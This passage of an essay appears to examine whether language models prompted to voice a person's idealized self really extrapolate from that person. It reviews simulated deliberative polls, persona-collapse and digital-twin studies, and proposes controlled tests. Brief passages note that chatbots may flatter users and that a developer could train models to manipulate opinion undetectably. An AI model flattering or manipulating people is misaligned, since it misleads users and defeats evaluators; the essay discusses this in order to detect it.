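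A change of opinion after such an event could come from the briefing, the experts, the other participants or simply from answering the questions twice. A control group helps separate these causes. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online polls, one of them spanning 32 countries, in which some people only answered the survey questions twice. These people's opinions generally drew closer together even though they received no information. A model's answers may also change when someone just repeats the question, so a before-and-after comparison of prompts needs the same kind of control.

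Goyal and colleagues were mainly interested in who changed places with whom. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of people's opinions before and after. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla think they should give 1%, 3% and 6%. After a discussion, the group's answers are 2%, 4% and 7%. If each person went up by one point, τ is 1. If Ana now answers 7%, Ben 4% and Carla 2%, τ is −1, although the group's average and spread are the same. In the real polls, τ was lower among people who deliberated than among the controls on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so deliberation reordered people more than a second survey did.

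The survey researcher Patrick Sturgis statistically estimated respondents' informed opinions and compared the estimates with the answers the same people gave after deliberating. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Knowledge had a strong effect on individuals' opinions, but many moved in opposite directions, so the changes largely cancelled out and collective opinion shifted substantially on only a minority of issues.

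This agreement is good evidence for both methods because they have different weaknesses. A statistical estimate can attribute to knowledge an effect that comes from caring about the issue, and group pressure can affect the results of a deliberative poll. But averages are a weak test of a model because individual changes cancel out. A model that left everyone's opinion unchanged would match most of the averages, and a model that was wrong about every individual might match them too.

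### A nuclear poll with simulated citizens

The most direct comparison so far uses a 2017 deliberative poll in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the poll with six language models.

For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, with the model playing one citizen in each. They took the profiles from real records of the poll's first survey, sampled so that initial opinion, sex and age matched the panel's. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents chose a side, read a short summary of each side's arguments and chose again. They then debated in 83 groups of six, speaking once in each of three rounds.

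Jang and colleagues also ran two variations with the same agents. In the sealed monologue, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. In the restated condition, the first speaking prompt told each agent which side the real person had taken in the first survey, unless that person had been undecided. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction among those who chose a side:

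| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue | After restated debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
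| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

Before the summaries, only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was close enough to the panel for chance to explain the difference. Information raised the panel's support for resuming by 2.3 points, but the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by almost 28 points in Qwen's case. Qwen still ended only about two points from the panel because it had started at 89%, so the shift and the final answer need to be checked separately.

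The panel's figure started at 57.0% and changed by only 2.2 points in the real deliberative session. The simulated debates moved the models' figures by up to 18 points, and in all six models a majority of agents ended up in favour of halting. After the debate, the closest model, GPT-4.1-mini, missed the panel's final figure by about 10 points, so predicting no change would have been more accurate than any of the models.

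The panel's percentage stayed steady, but it leaves out undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. Among all members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The main change in the real poll was that people made up their minds. When Jang and colleagues offered the agents an "undecided" option, between 11% and 67% took it at the start and between 0% and 27% after the debate. The agents therefore became more decided too, though the share who started undecided varied widely between models.

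The models did better at telling groups apart. In the real first survey, 21 pairs of groups, by sex, age, region or party, differed by more than five points. The agents put 17 to 21 of these pairs in the right order, depending on the model, though their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. On eight other policy questions, where the personas had no party, GPT-6-sol got the order right in only 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Party may explain the better result on the reactors. Ana's profile doesn't mention a party, although her distrust of charities could serve a similar purpose.

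### How the simulated citizens changed their minds

Hearing other speakers in the debates had a detectable but small effect in most models. Agents who saw only their own statements ended within nine points of those who heard five others, and within four points in four of the models. On the other policy questions, agents who saw only their own statements also changed sides nearly as often as agents in the debates.

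This bears on Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together, which seemed to need several simulated people who could change one another. Simulated people can politely discuss each other's points without anyone changing sides. Two other models, acting as judges, scored such groups as high on justification, respect and responsiveness as groups in which some people did. So if someone simulates ten years of conversations between Ana and her friends, a convincing transcript won't show that the friends influenced her.

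Jang and colleagues then tested how agents respond to an argument from different sources. Each agent read an argument against the side it had taken after the summaries. The wording stayed the same, but the label attributed it to the agent's own last turn, to an expert, to another participant or to nobody. The table gives the share of agents who ended up on the argument's side:

| Model | Another participant | Expert | No source | Own last turn |
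|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1% | 33.5% | 74.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8% | 21.5% | 37.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7% | 14.7% | 36.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2% | 16.3% | 42.4% | 84.9% |

People in real deliberative polls seem to influence one another more. In a third poll, with 617 participants, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved towards the side their members spoke in favour of, and moved more when the speakers justified what they said. Participants who hadn't spoken on the topic also moved, though slightly less. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the speakers caused the change, but the pattern is very different from the behaviour of agents that discount an argument because a fellow participant made it.

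The strong effect of an agent's own words makes sense because a model that continues a character should stay consistent with what the character has just said. So if a prompt includes an earlier answer in which Ana argued for 5%, the model will probably repeat 5%, whatever its new instructions are. Facts given without a source may also move the answer more than the same facts attributed to "an expert".

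Restating a position in the prompt similarly brought the final figures closer to the panel's, and for GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the agents had mostly copied the position in the prompt. In 30% to 49% of cases, that position was on a different side from the one the agent had chosen after reading the summaries. Of those agents, 88% to 100% ended on the side in the prompt.

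The first line of Ana's profile, that she gives 1%, also restates a position. On the other policy questions, adding one sentence that named an agent's side cut the share of GPT-6-sol agents who changed sides from 48% to zero. Ana's first line could likewise keep her idealized answer near 1%, whatever she has learned. A writer could test this by removing the line from both prompts and measuring the shift again.

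When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, all of them knew how the real poll had ended, and models told to set knowledge aside often fail to. To test whether this affected the results, the researchers gave the plant an invented name and removed the date and some place names. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's post-debate support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. Knowing the outcome therefore doesn't explain the mismatch, and it may have made some models look better than they were.

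### How far the Shin-Kori result reaches

Five attributes are very little to know about someone. Two people of the same age, sex, province, occupation and party can disagree about nuclear power because one lives near a reactor or lost money on a bad investment. Ana's five lines describe her beliefs and wishes, which are more relevant to her question than her province would be, so a model might do better with her. But longer descriptions don't guarantee better answers. On the eight policy questions, GPT-6-sol was still about 30 points from the real survey on average when it was given a written life story as well as the demographic facts.

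The model also received much less information than the panel. Each summary had about 340 Korean characters, while the panel had presentations, study materials and a three-day session with experts and moderators. Jang and colleagues wrote the summaries themselves, and the case for halting included Fukushima and the 3.8 million people who live within 30 kilometres of the site. People who read only these summaries might also have turned against the reactors. No human control group read them, so the summaries could explain part of the difference in direction.

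The models ran with reasoning switched off, and several were their developers' smaller versions, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do with time to reason. The organizers released individual answers only for the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare the agents with the panel as a whole, but not each agent with the person whose record it used. Even if the averages had matched, the comparison would not have shown whether the agents that changed their answers were based on the people who changed theirs.

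*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a related problem on a wider range of topics. In 1,980 five-agent discussions of 12 subjects from citizens' assemblies, the agents were about as respectful as people and justified their positions about as much. But they started with roughly a third of the variety of views found in human assemblies, and their views then spread apart, whereas people's usually draw together. This second difference is less certain than the first, because opinions in Goyal and colleagues' human polls sometimes converged and sometimes diverged, and because agents who begin almost in agreement have little room to move closer.

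None of these experiments tested an idealized-self prompt like the one written for Ana, and no prompt told the agents that they were wiser or had reflected for years. The agents received information to stand in for knowing more and a simulated discussion to stand in for thinking longer, but they didn't change as the panel did. This makes it hard to assume that a model will be right about Ana without checking it against people like her.

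Such a check would need individual data. Researchers could recruit 400 people who give about 1%, write a short profile of each, and have a model predict what each will think after reading a charity's accounts and discussing them for a weekend. If Sᵢ is the predicted shift for person i and Δᵢ is the actual one, they could fit

Δᵢ = a + bSᵢ + error

A perfect model would give a = 0, b = 1 and very little error. If b were near zero, the model's predictions would not help identify who changes, even if their average were right. The model should also beat two simple forecasts, that nobody will change and that everybody will change by the same amount.

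### Models that talk to people instead of playing them

A model can also help Ana by discussing the question with her, so that any change of mind is her own. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge whether this kind of influence is good. They reason that people who disagree about tax or nuclear power can still agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with a model move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is some reason to think the influence is legitimate.

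In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of them discussed a topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. The poll topics covered 65 proposals, such as a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. Conversations on the poll topics averaged ten minutes, and about 44% of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views.

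Average opinions on the proposals tended to move as they had in the deliberative polls, both for the American political questions (p = 0.02) and for questions about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). No association was detectable among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

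This result is encouraging and doesn't conflict with the Shin-Kori experiment. The people in this study brought their own values and experience to the conversation, so the model didn't have to guess them. A model may be good at telling Ana things that would change her mind but still be bad at predicting what she will conclude.

An association across 65 proposals is still a loose standard, because it can hold even when the shifts are much smaller than in the polls or when some go the wrong way. The conversations with models also failed to reproduce the narrowing of partisan gaps, one of deliberation's best-known effects. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after the conversations it hadn't detectably changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models may tell people what they want to hear.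 The absence of anyone from the other party in the conversation may also matter.

Deliberative polls are an imperfect standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They also warn against training models to match the polls. A developer who did that could produce matching changes of opinion through manipulation, and the comparison would no longer detect it.

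### If Ana accepts the answer

A seemingly simpler test is to show Ana the answer, though several things could lead her to agree with it. Suppose she reads that a better-informed Ana would give 5%, along with the reasons, and replies, "Yes, that's what I really think." By Yudkowsky's standard, such ready agreement would put the answer at a short distance from her.

She may have recognized the answer, which is what a defender of the prompt hopes for. In that case, 5% follows from what she already believed and wanted, and the model only put it into words.

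The answer may also have persuaded Ana of a view she didn't hold before, with a good argument or only a fluent one. If she would have accepted a well-written case for 2% just as readily, her agreement doesn't show that 5% was her extrapolated volition. In DeliberationBench, ten minutes with a chatbot changed many people's views, and young adults who met simulated older versions of themselves tended to move towards whichever life they heard about.

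Or she may have enjoyed the description. An answer from her "more generous self" implies that Ana is generous deep down, and she can agree without having to do anything. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same vague, mostly flattering personality sketch, presenting it as written for that student. On average, the students rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. A model trained partly on people's approval is likely to be good at writing such sketches.

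Rejection is no easier to interpret. If Ana refuses 5%, the model may have been wrong about her, or the answer may lie at Yudkowsky's medium distance, in which case she might still come to accept it. A defender who counts every acceptance as a success and every rejection as a sign of distance makes the claim untestable.

The philosopher Francisco Lara objects to machines that give moral advice for a different reason. When a system works out the answer and the user only approves it, the user hasn't done the reflecting and is no better at thinking about the next question. Lara would prefer a system that questions its user, as Socrates did. Lang's joint reasoning has a similar aim.

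Whether this matters depends on what Ana wants. Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, loses nothing if he drinks the clear fluids without studying physiology. But Ana wishes she were more generous, and setting up a larger transfer because a machine recommended it may not make her so. She may also be unable to explain the 5% to her sister, and may drop it at the first objection. People often act on a friend's judgment first and understand it later, as a defender could point out. But until Ana understands the advice, her acceptance mostly shows that she trusts the adviser.

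### Blind alternatives and a delay

A better test of acceptance would hide which answer is the idealized one. Before Ana reads anything, she writes down her current figure and her reasons. The model then writes three answers of the same length and warmth. One comes from the idealized-self prompt and recommends 5%. The other two come from prompts to argue as convincingly as possible for 2% and 10%. All three compliment her equally, on her generosity or her good sense. Ana sees them in random order, without labels, and picks the one closest to what she would conclude after careful thought.

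One correct choice is weak evidence, since she would make it by luck a third of the time. If she guessed on twelve such questions about her life, she would pick the idealized answer eight or more times only about 2% of the time. But the alternatives must not be too easy to rule out, because if 10% would leave her unable to pay the rent, she is choosing between only two answers.

Comparing several answers side by side could still influence her, so researchers could instead show each person only one. Suppose 70% of the people who read their idealized answer accept it, and 60% of those who read an equally polished alternative accept that. Without the second group, researchers might report that 70% of people recognize their better selves, when at most 10 points of this could come from the answer being right for them. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

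√( (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 100 ) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

Chance could then easily produce the whole difference. With 400 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, and a 10-point difference would be fairly convincing.

A delay helps with flattery. Two weeks later, researchers could ask the participants for a figure again without showing them the text, and also ask for the best objection to it. Each explanation leads to somewhat different expectations:

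| Explanation | If Ana had read the case for 2% instead | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | She would probably have rejected it | She still says about 5% and gives reasons from her own life |
| Persuasion | She would probably have accepted it | She may still say 5%, mostly for the reasons in the text |
| Flattery | She would have accepted it if it praised her as much | She has probably gone back to about 1% |

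The delay can't distinguish recognition from persuasion, because a good argument can change someone's mind for years. The comparison with the 2% answer is a better way to distinguish them. Asking people how much they actually give to charity would also be more informative than asking for their opinions, although someone can sincerely accept 5% and still fail to give it.

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by not showing Ana the answer until she has done her own thinking. They seal the model's prediction. Ana then reads the accounts, talks to people who give more than she does and people who give less, and takes a few weeks to decide. The researchers open the prediction only after she has decided. The model can't have persuaded or flattered her, and she has done the reflecting that Lara asks for.

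If the sealed prediction is 5% and Ana decides on 3%, the model is off by two percentage points, the same error as predicting that she would stay at 1%. One case is not enough to judge the model, so the researchers would need many people. Even then, they would be testing its predictions only against a few weeks of learning and thought, because nobody can observe what Ana would decide if she knew everything.

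## Telling idealization from a stereotype of wisdom

Sealing a prediction and waiting for Ana to make up her mind takes weeks, and the test has to be repeated with other people. A prompt writer can first run quicker checks that use only the model. He changes one thing in the prompt and sees whether the answer changes as it should if the model is extrapolating from Ana. If it doesn't, the answer may come from a stereotype of wisdom that has little to do with her. This stereotype consists of the tone and opinions that the model associates with thoughtful people in general. To recognise it, the writer needs some idea of what it contains.

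### What people take wisdom to be

Models learn about wise people mostly from human writing, so popular beliefs about wisdom are a reasonable place to start. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare ten individuals who faced a difficult choice with no clear answer. These included a scientist, a teacher, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participants themselves. Participants judged which of two individuals would be more likely to do things such as think logically or care about others' feelings. They also rated how wise each individual was.

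The judgments fell along two dimensions. Reflective orientation covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and drawing on experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers care for people's feelings, attention to their perspectives and humility. Wisdom ratings correlated more strongly with reflective orientation (0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (0.23). Among people who seemed equally reflective, the more caring ones generally got lower wisdom ratings, although people who seemed strong on both dimensions got the highest ratings.

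To explain this pattern, Rudnev and colleagues mention people who "give indiscriminately", whom others may admire without thinking them wise. They didn't test that example, but it suggests that a wiser Ana might differ from a more generous Ana. A writer who uses the words interchangeably may get a different percentage with each.

The popular picture of wisdom includes boldness as well as caution. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) collects behaviours that people in earlier studies called wise. Many are unsurprising, such as listening to all sides, thinking things through and seeking compromise. But the list also includes taking risks and standing by one's values, and some people described doing what was right even when it meant a personal sacrifice. A woman who gave away 20% of her income despite her sister's objections could fit this bolder part of the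 picture. A model that always recommends giving a moderate amount has learned only the cautious part.

The wise-reasoning model, associated with Igor Grossmann, is one psychological definition of wisdom. Its four parts are intellectual humility, seeing other people's perspectives, integrating those perspectives, and recognizing uncertainty and change. In one of its questionnaires, people recall a recent conflict and report whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes.

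None of the four parts implies a percentage, so Ana could do all of them and settle on 1% or 20%. But each part has typical phrases that a model can write without doing the reasoning, such as "I may be wrong about this" for humility, "on the other hand" for perspective-taking, and "it depends" for uncertainty.

The word "wise" is also too vague to identify one improvement. Glück and Weststrate report that different measures of wisdom usually correlate with one another at no more than 0.30, and that there is no outside standard for who is wise. Many people also treat wisdom as a trait that doesn't depend on how well a person reasons. In *Wisdom Once Gained Is Not Easily Lost* (Barber, Kireeva and colleagues, 2020), most of 1,519 adults thought that wisdom could survive serious cognitive decline or Alzheimer's disease. Describing Ana as wise in the prompt may similarly lead a model to change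 her character without improving how she thinks about charity.

### The model's ordinary character

Chat models already have many of the traits that people call wise. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to pirate, and separately express 240 traits. They compared the models' average internal activity for each role and trait with their activity when answering as themselves. The traits closest to the default character included calm, methodical and moderate in Gemma 2, patient and diplomatic in Llama 3.3, and pensive in Qwen 3. The fool and the zealot were among the roles furthest from the default in Gemma and Llama.

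It may therefore be hard to tell a model that is playing a wise Ana from one that has stopped playing Ana. "Generous" was also among the five closest traits in Qwen and Llama. Ana wishes she were more generous, so the answers would become more generous whether the model followed her wish or returned to its own character.

Other wise figures, such as the prophet in Gemma and the hermit in Llama, were near the opposite end from the default, along with bards and ghosts. Pushing the models' activity far in that direction often made them write in a mystical or theatrical style. So "a wise old sage" may produce a different stereotype from "a thoughtful adult", and a writer who tries only one wording will miss the other. These models are small or medium-sized, though, and personas with similar internal activity may still give different advice.

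In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), nine families of models answered a set of dilemmas and, of the five virtues measured, scored highest on practical wisdom, averaging 90.4 out of 100. If a model already answers this way without a persona, an instruction to be wiser can't raise its score much.

The clearest evidence about advice comes from Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They use "persona" to mean the approach a single reply takes, and distinguish five. A Healer comforts people while helping them think for themselves, and a Stoic challenges them constructively. A Technician gives neutral, practical help. An Enabler comforts people in a way that bypasses their judgment, and a Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

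Kumar and colleagues took 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit and compared the replies that other users had favoured with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies were Healer replies, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. They summarised the variety with the effective number of approaches:

N = exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ )

where pₖ is the share of replies that take approach k. If all five are equally common, N is 5. If 95% of replies take one approach and 5% take another, N is about 1.2. The human replies scored 3.87 and the models between 1.01 and 1.45. Another language model classified the replies, and using a different one changed the size of this gap but not its direction.

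Much of the reassurance seems to come from fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, a smaller open model, Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the raw version to 70.2% after training on example conversations and 74.0% in the finished version. Training the finished model to imitate human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, between 57% and 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. Experienced advice-givers usually preferred the model's original reassurance, both for how the person would feel now and for how much it would help later.

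The models in this study answered as themselves, so the result doesn't show how they would answer as Ana, but it does show the tendency her persona has to overcome. A Healer would probably tell her that 1% is a good start and that she can build on it when she feels ready. A better-informed Ana might tell herself, much less kindly, that waste was only ever an excuse. OLMo could sometimes write that kind of reply, but rarely without help. In 7.9% of the cases that called for a challenge, at least one of its six attempts was a constructive challenge. With hints taken from the human reply, the rate rose to between 21.7% and 23.1%.

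Models have other defaults besides moderation and reassurance. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that models tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" more often than "yes". For Ana, inaction means staying at 1%, so the model's defaults could pull her answer down as well as up.

### What an assistant would rather be

If a model has its own ideal, it might substitute that ideal for Ana's. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had four models choose between qualities that a future update could improve, using every pair from a list of 32 in both orders. The models chose honesty in 84.3% of its comparisons, caring about the people the model works with in 80.2%, and pride in 9.7%. Resistance to other people's influence and independence from their judgments ranked in the bottom third. Yazan describes the result as a deferent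 ideal self.

The models were more indulgent when the update was for another AI assistant. Pride rose from 17.7% to 37.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, and satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1% to 41.9% for Gemma 4. A model may therefore have one ideal for itself and another for Ana, so it is risky to predict its ideal for her from its ideal for itself. Nearly half of the decisive choices by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 also flipped when the two options changed places. Yazan's design stops this order effect from biasing the ranking, but the flips make the ranking weak evidence of a settled ideal.

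The ranking is most useful for choosing whom to test. A better Ana who is honest, caring and generous resembles what the assistant would pick for itself, so a more informative test is someone who wishes she were prouder, or cared less about what her family thinks of her. If the model can describe that woman's better self without making her humble and accommodating, it is probably describing her rather than a stereotype of wisdom.

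### What prompts for good character change

No published experiment seems to have given a model many people's profiles, added an idealizing condition, and checked whether each answer still reflected the person's profile. Experiments with simulated future selves come closest, but they studied effects on users. Jeon and colleagues, for example, studied how detailed and realistic participants found the model's letters. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from prompts that give a model virtues or personality traits.

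*Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making*, a bachelor's thesis by Schnell (2026), gave Gemma 4 different profiles that scored it from 1 to 5 on courage, justice, temperance and wisdom. For each of 616 pairs of a value (such as honesty or pleasure) and a setting (such as work or family), the model stated how much it agreed with the value, then chose among six actions in a scenario, three that expressed the value and three that went against it.

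Statements and actions pointed the same way 81.1% of the time with no profile and 80.2% with balanced profiles, by a measure that adjusts for the model's tendency to agree with everything. But the balanced profiles reduced the average gap between the strength of the stated agreement and the strength of the chosen action by about a fifth. Scores of 3 worked better than scores of 5. Schnell suggests that the model may respond more to a general signal of high moral character than to the separate virtues, which is what a wisdom stereotype would look like.

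With the low-virtue profiles, agreement between the model's statements and actions dropped to 21.5%. Almost all of the mismatches went the same way. In 61.7% of the scenarios, the model said it disagreed with a value and then chose an action that expressed it. The profile changed what the model claimed to care about much more than what it did. If this holds for other models, a persona who claims to care little about charity might still give 5%. The thesis covers only one model and uses numerical profiles rather than descriptions of people, so the result needs repeating.

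In *IROTE*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) call a similar problem superficial elicitation. A prompt can change a model's answers to a personality questionnaire without affecting its behaviour in open-ended tasks. In their example, Mistral-7B received a life story about growing up in a close-knit community and valuing connection, but then wrote a story about a rainy day indoors.

The problem varied in their own results. With a life-story prompt, GPT-4o's score on a moral questionnaire rose from 7.5 to 9.2. On a task where it had to complete sentences designed to draw out immoral content, its score improved only from 65.9 to 62.2 (lower is better), while other prompts brought it below 48. But in GPT-4o's answers about controversial topics, the same kind of life story raised its score for expressing a chosen value from 33.6 to 93.1. Superficial elicitation is therefore a risk to check for,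 but it doesn't always happen. The researchers were also promoting their own method as the remedy, and the models they tested are now old.

Asking for a single percentage is more like asking a questionnaire item than setting an open-ended task. The writer can then ask for Ana's monthly budget, or for her reply when her brother wants to borrow €500. If the Ana who chose 5% then budgets nothing for charity, the idealization has changed little besides that number.

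### Five changes to the prompt

Suppose that the idealized-self prompt, with the mosquito-net charity's accounts supplied, gives 5% for Ana. The writer can now make five changes. For each one, extrapolation and the stereotype predict different results:

| Test | What the writer changes | If the model extrapolates from Ana | If it plays a wise person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped profile | He runs the same instruction with someone else's five lines | The percentage and the reasons change with the person | Both stay about the same |
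| Reversed facts | The accounts now show that most of the money is wasted | Ana stays near 1% | She still gives about 5% |
| Generic wise person | He removes the profile and asks what a wise person would give | The answer differs from Ana's, for reasons found in her lines | The answer matches Ana's |
| Reversed aspirations | Ana now wishes she were less generous | Her answer falls | She still gives about 5% |
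| Constant tone | The baseline and idealized Anas speak in the same tone | Most of the shift remains | Most of the shift disappears |

Each prompt needs perhaps 40 runs.

### Swapped profiles and a slope of 0.1

The swapped-profile control is more informative with several people. Suppose Ana gives 1% of her income, Dov gives 10% and Mira gives 20%, and that the same idealizing instruction produces 7%, 8% and 9% for them. These figures are invented. If xᵢ is what each person gives now and yᵢ is the idealized answer, the slope of the line that fits the three points best is

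b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ≈ 19 / 181 ≈ 0.1

A person who gives 10 points more than someone else today gives only about one point more after idealization, a slope of about 0.1. If the instruction had added three points to everyone's giving, the slope would be 1. Idealization moves people's answers toward about 7.7%, the level at which the idealized answer equals the starting one, so Ana's giving rises by 6 points and Mira's falls by 11.

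With 40 runs per person and a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the slope is about 0.04. Random sampling therefore couldn't turn a slope of 1 into 0.1, though a different set of three people might have a different slope.

The model's answers seem to depend very little on who these people are, but people who learn the same facts may really come to agree. Ana might give little because she overestimates waste. Mira might give a fifth of her income because she once read that €20 saves a life, when the true figure is far higher. Once both knew the truth, Ana would give more and Mira less. A defender of extrapolation would expect some convergence whenever people differ mainly in their beliefs, and the slope can't distinguish this convergence from a stereotype.

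A steep slope wouldn't prove idealization either, because the model could produce a slope near 1 by copying the percentage in each profile, much as the simulated citizens in the Shin-Kori debates ended on whichever side the prompt had given them. The writer should also read the reasons the model gives. If Dov's 8% comes with a paragraph about trusting charities, and his profile never mentions trust, the model took that reason from somewhere else.

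A much larger study of real people gives some idea of what to expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulated "digital twin" of each person from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran the same new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes in total.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
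|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Leaving out all information about the person barely changes this accuracy. The profile slightly improves the correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. Swapped-profile tests should therefore look at differences between people rather than average error.

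The model might make better use of Ana's five lines than of 500 answers, because all five bear on her question, but it might also ignore them. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models received a person's true personality scores and had to fill in the questionnaire to match, and only GPT-4 did so convincingly.

Passing the swapped-profile test would show that the model isn't using one stereotype for everybody, but it could still be using a separate stereotype for each type of person. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the political party in a persona explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as it did in real ones. Similarly, the model may have one stereotype of a wise person for people who distrust charities and another for people who trust them. Telling it to avoid stereotypes is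 unlikely to help, because in that research the instruction only made each simulated person's answers more random. A better check is to change one line of the profile at a time. If replacing "Her family comes first" with "She has no close family" doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't using that line.

### Why reversing the facts does more

If the three people agree because they have learned the same facts, different facts should move each of them, and by different amounts. The writer can check for this to test whether learning the same facts explains the slope.

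Suppose the facts that produced 7%, 8% and 9% were that an invented charity spends €86 of every €100 on mosquito nets, and that it saves a life for about €4,000. In the reversed version it spends €14 on nets, and a life therefore costs nearly €25,000. Everything else on the page stays the same, including the cheerful tone. Dov gives to the choir he sings in and has never cared how it spends the money, so accounts for mosquito nets shouldn't matter much to him. The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts:

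| Person | Good accounts | Bad accounts, if the model uses the person's beliefs | Bad accounts, if it plays a wise person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who suspects waste | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Dov, who supports his choir | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Mira, who thinks giving is very cheap | 9% | 3% | 8% |

Ana's drop isn't enough by itself. A generic wise person would also give less to a wasteful charity, so a model could respond sensibly to the accounts without using anything about her. The telling comparison is between Ana and Dov:

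D = (Ana good − Ana bad) − (Dov good − Dov bad)

If the model uses their beliefs, D is (7 − 1) − (8 − 8) = 6 points. If it plays a wise person, D is (7 − 6) − (8 − 7) = 0, and it would still be zero if the wise person's reactions were stronger by the same amount for both. With 40 runs in each of the four conditions and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of D is about 0.95 points, so a D of 6 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

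This test distinguishes the two explanations better than the slope does because here they predict different things. Informed people who agree about a good charity have no reason to keep giving the same amount when it turns out to be a bad one.

Ana could learn that this charity is wasteful and sensibly give 5% to a different one, which would look like the stereotype. The writer can prevent this by having the accounts describe all the charities she is considering. He should also use the same invented name in both versions, so that the effects of name and category can't explain a difference between them. Lee and colleagues designed their invented items to account for these effects.

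A large D would show that the model connects Ana's suspicion of waste to evidence about waste, but not how the real Ana would react, since she might dismiss the accounts.

### A wise person with no profile

The next test removes Ana altogether:

> A wise and thoughtful person earns €30,000 a year. What percentage of their income should they give to charity, and why?

If this prompt gives about 7.7%, the figure Ana, Dov and Mira all moved towards, the stereotype becomes a much better explanation of the slope. The writer should run the prompt without the accounts, because a wise person who has read them might agree with an informed Ana for good reasons.

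Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this kind of control to test whether models know themselves. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and had each model predict its own rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. This is little evidence of self-knowledge, because the correlation was higher when the models were asked the same question about capable AI agents in general (0.28), and higher still when a model's behaviour was predicted from other models' answers about themselves (0.35).

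Without the generic question, Blandfort and Pawar would have found a positive correlation and could plausibly have attributed it to self-knowledge. An idealized answer for Ana could mislead in the same way. It might fit her quite well because it would fit most people on €30,000, and she might recognise herself in it for the same reason Forer's students recognised themselves in his sketch.

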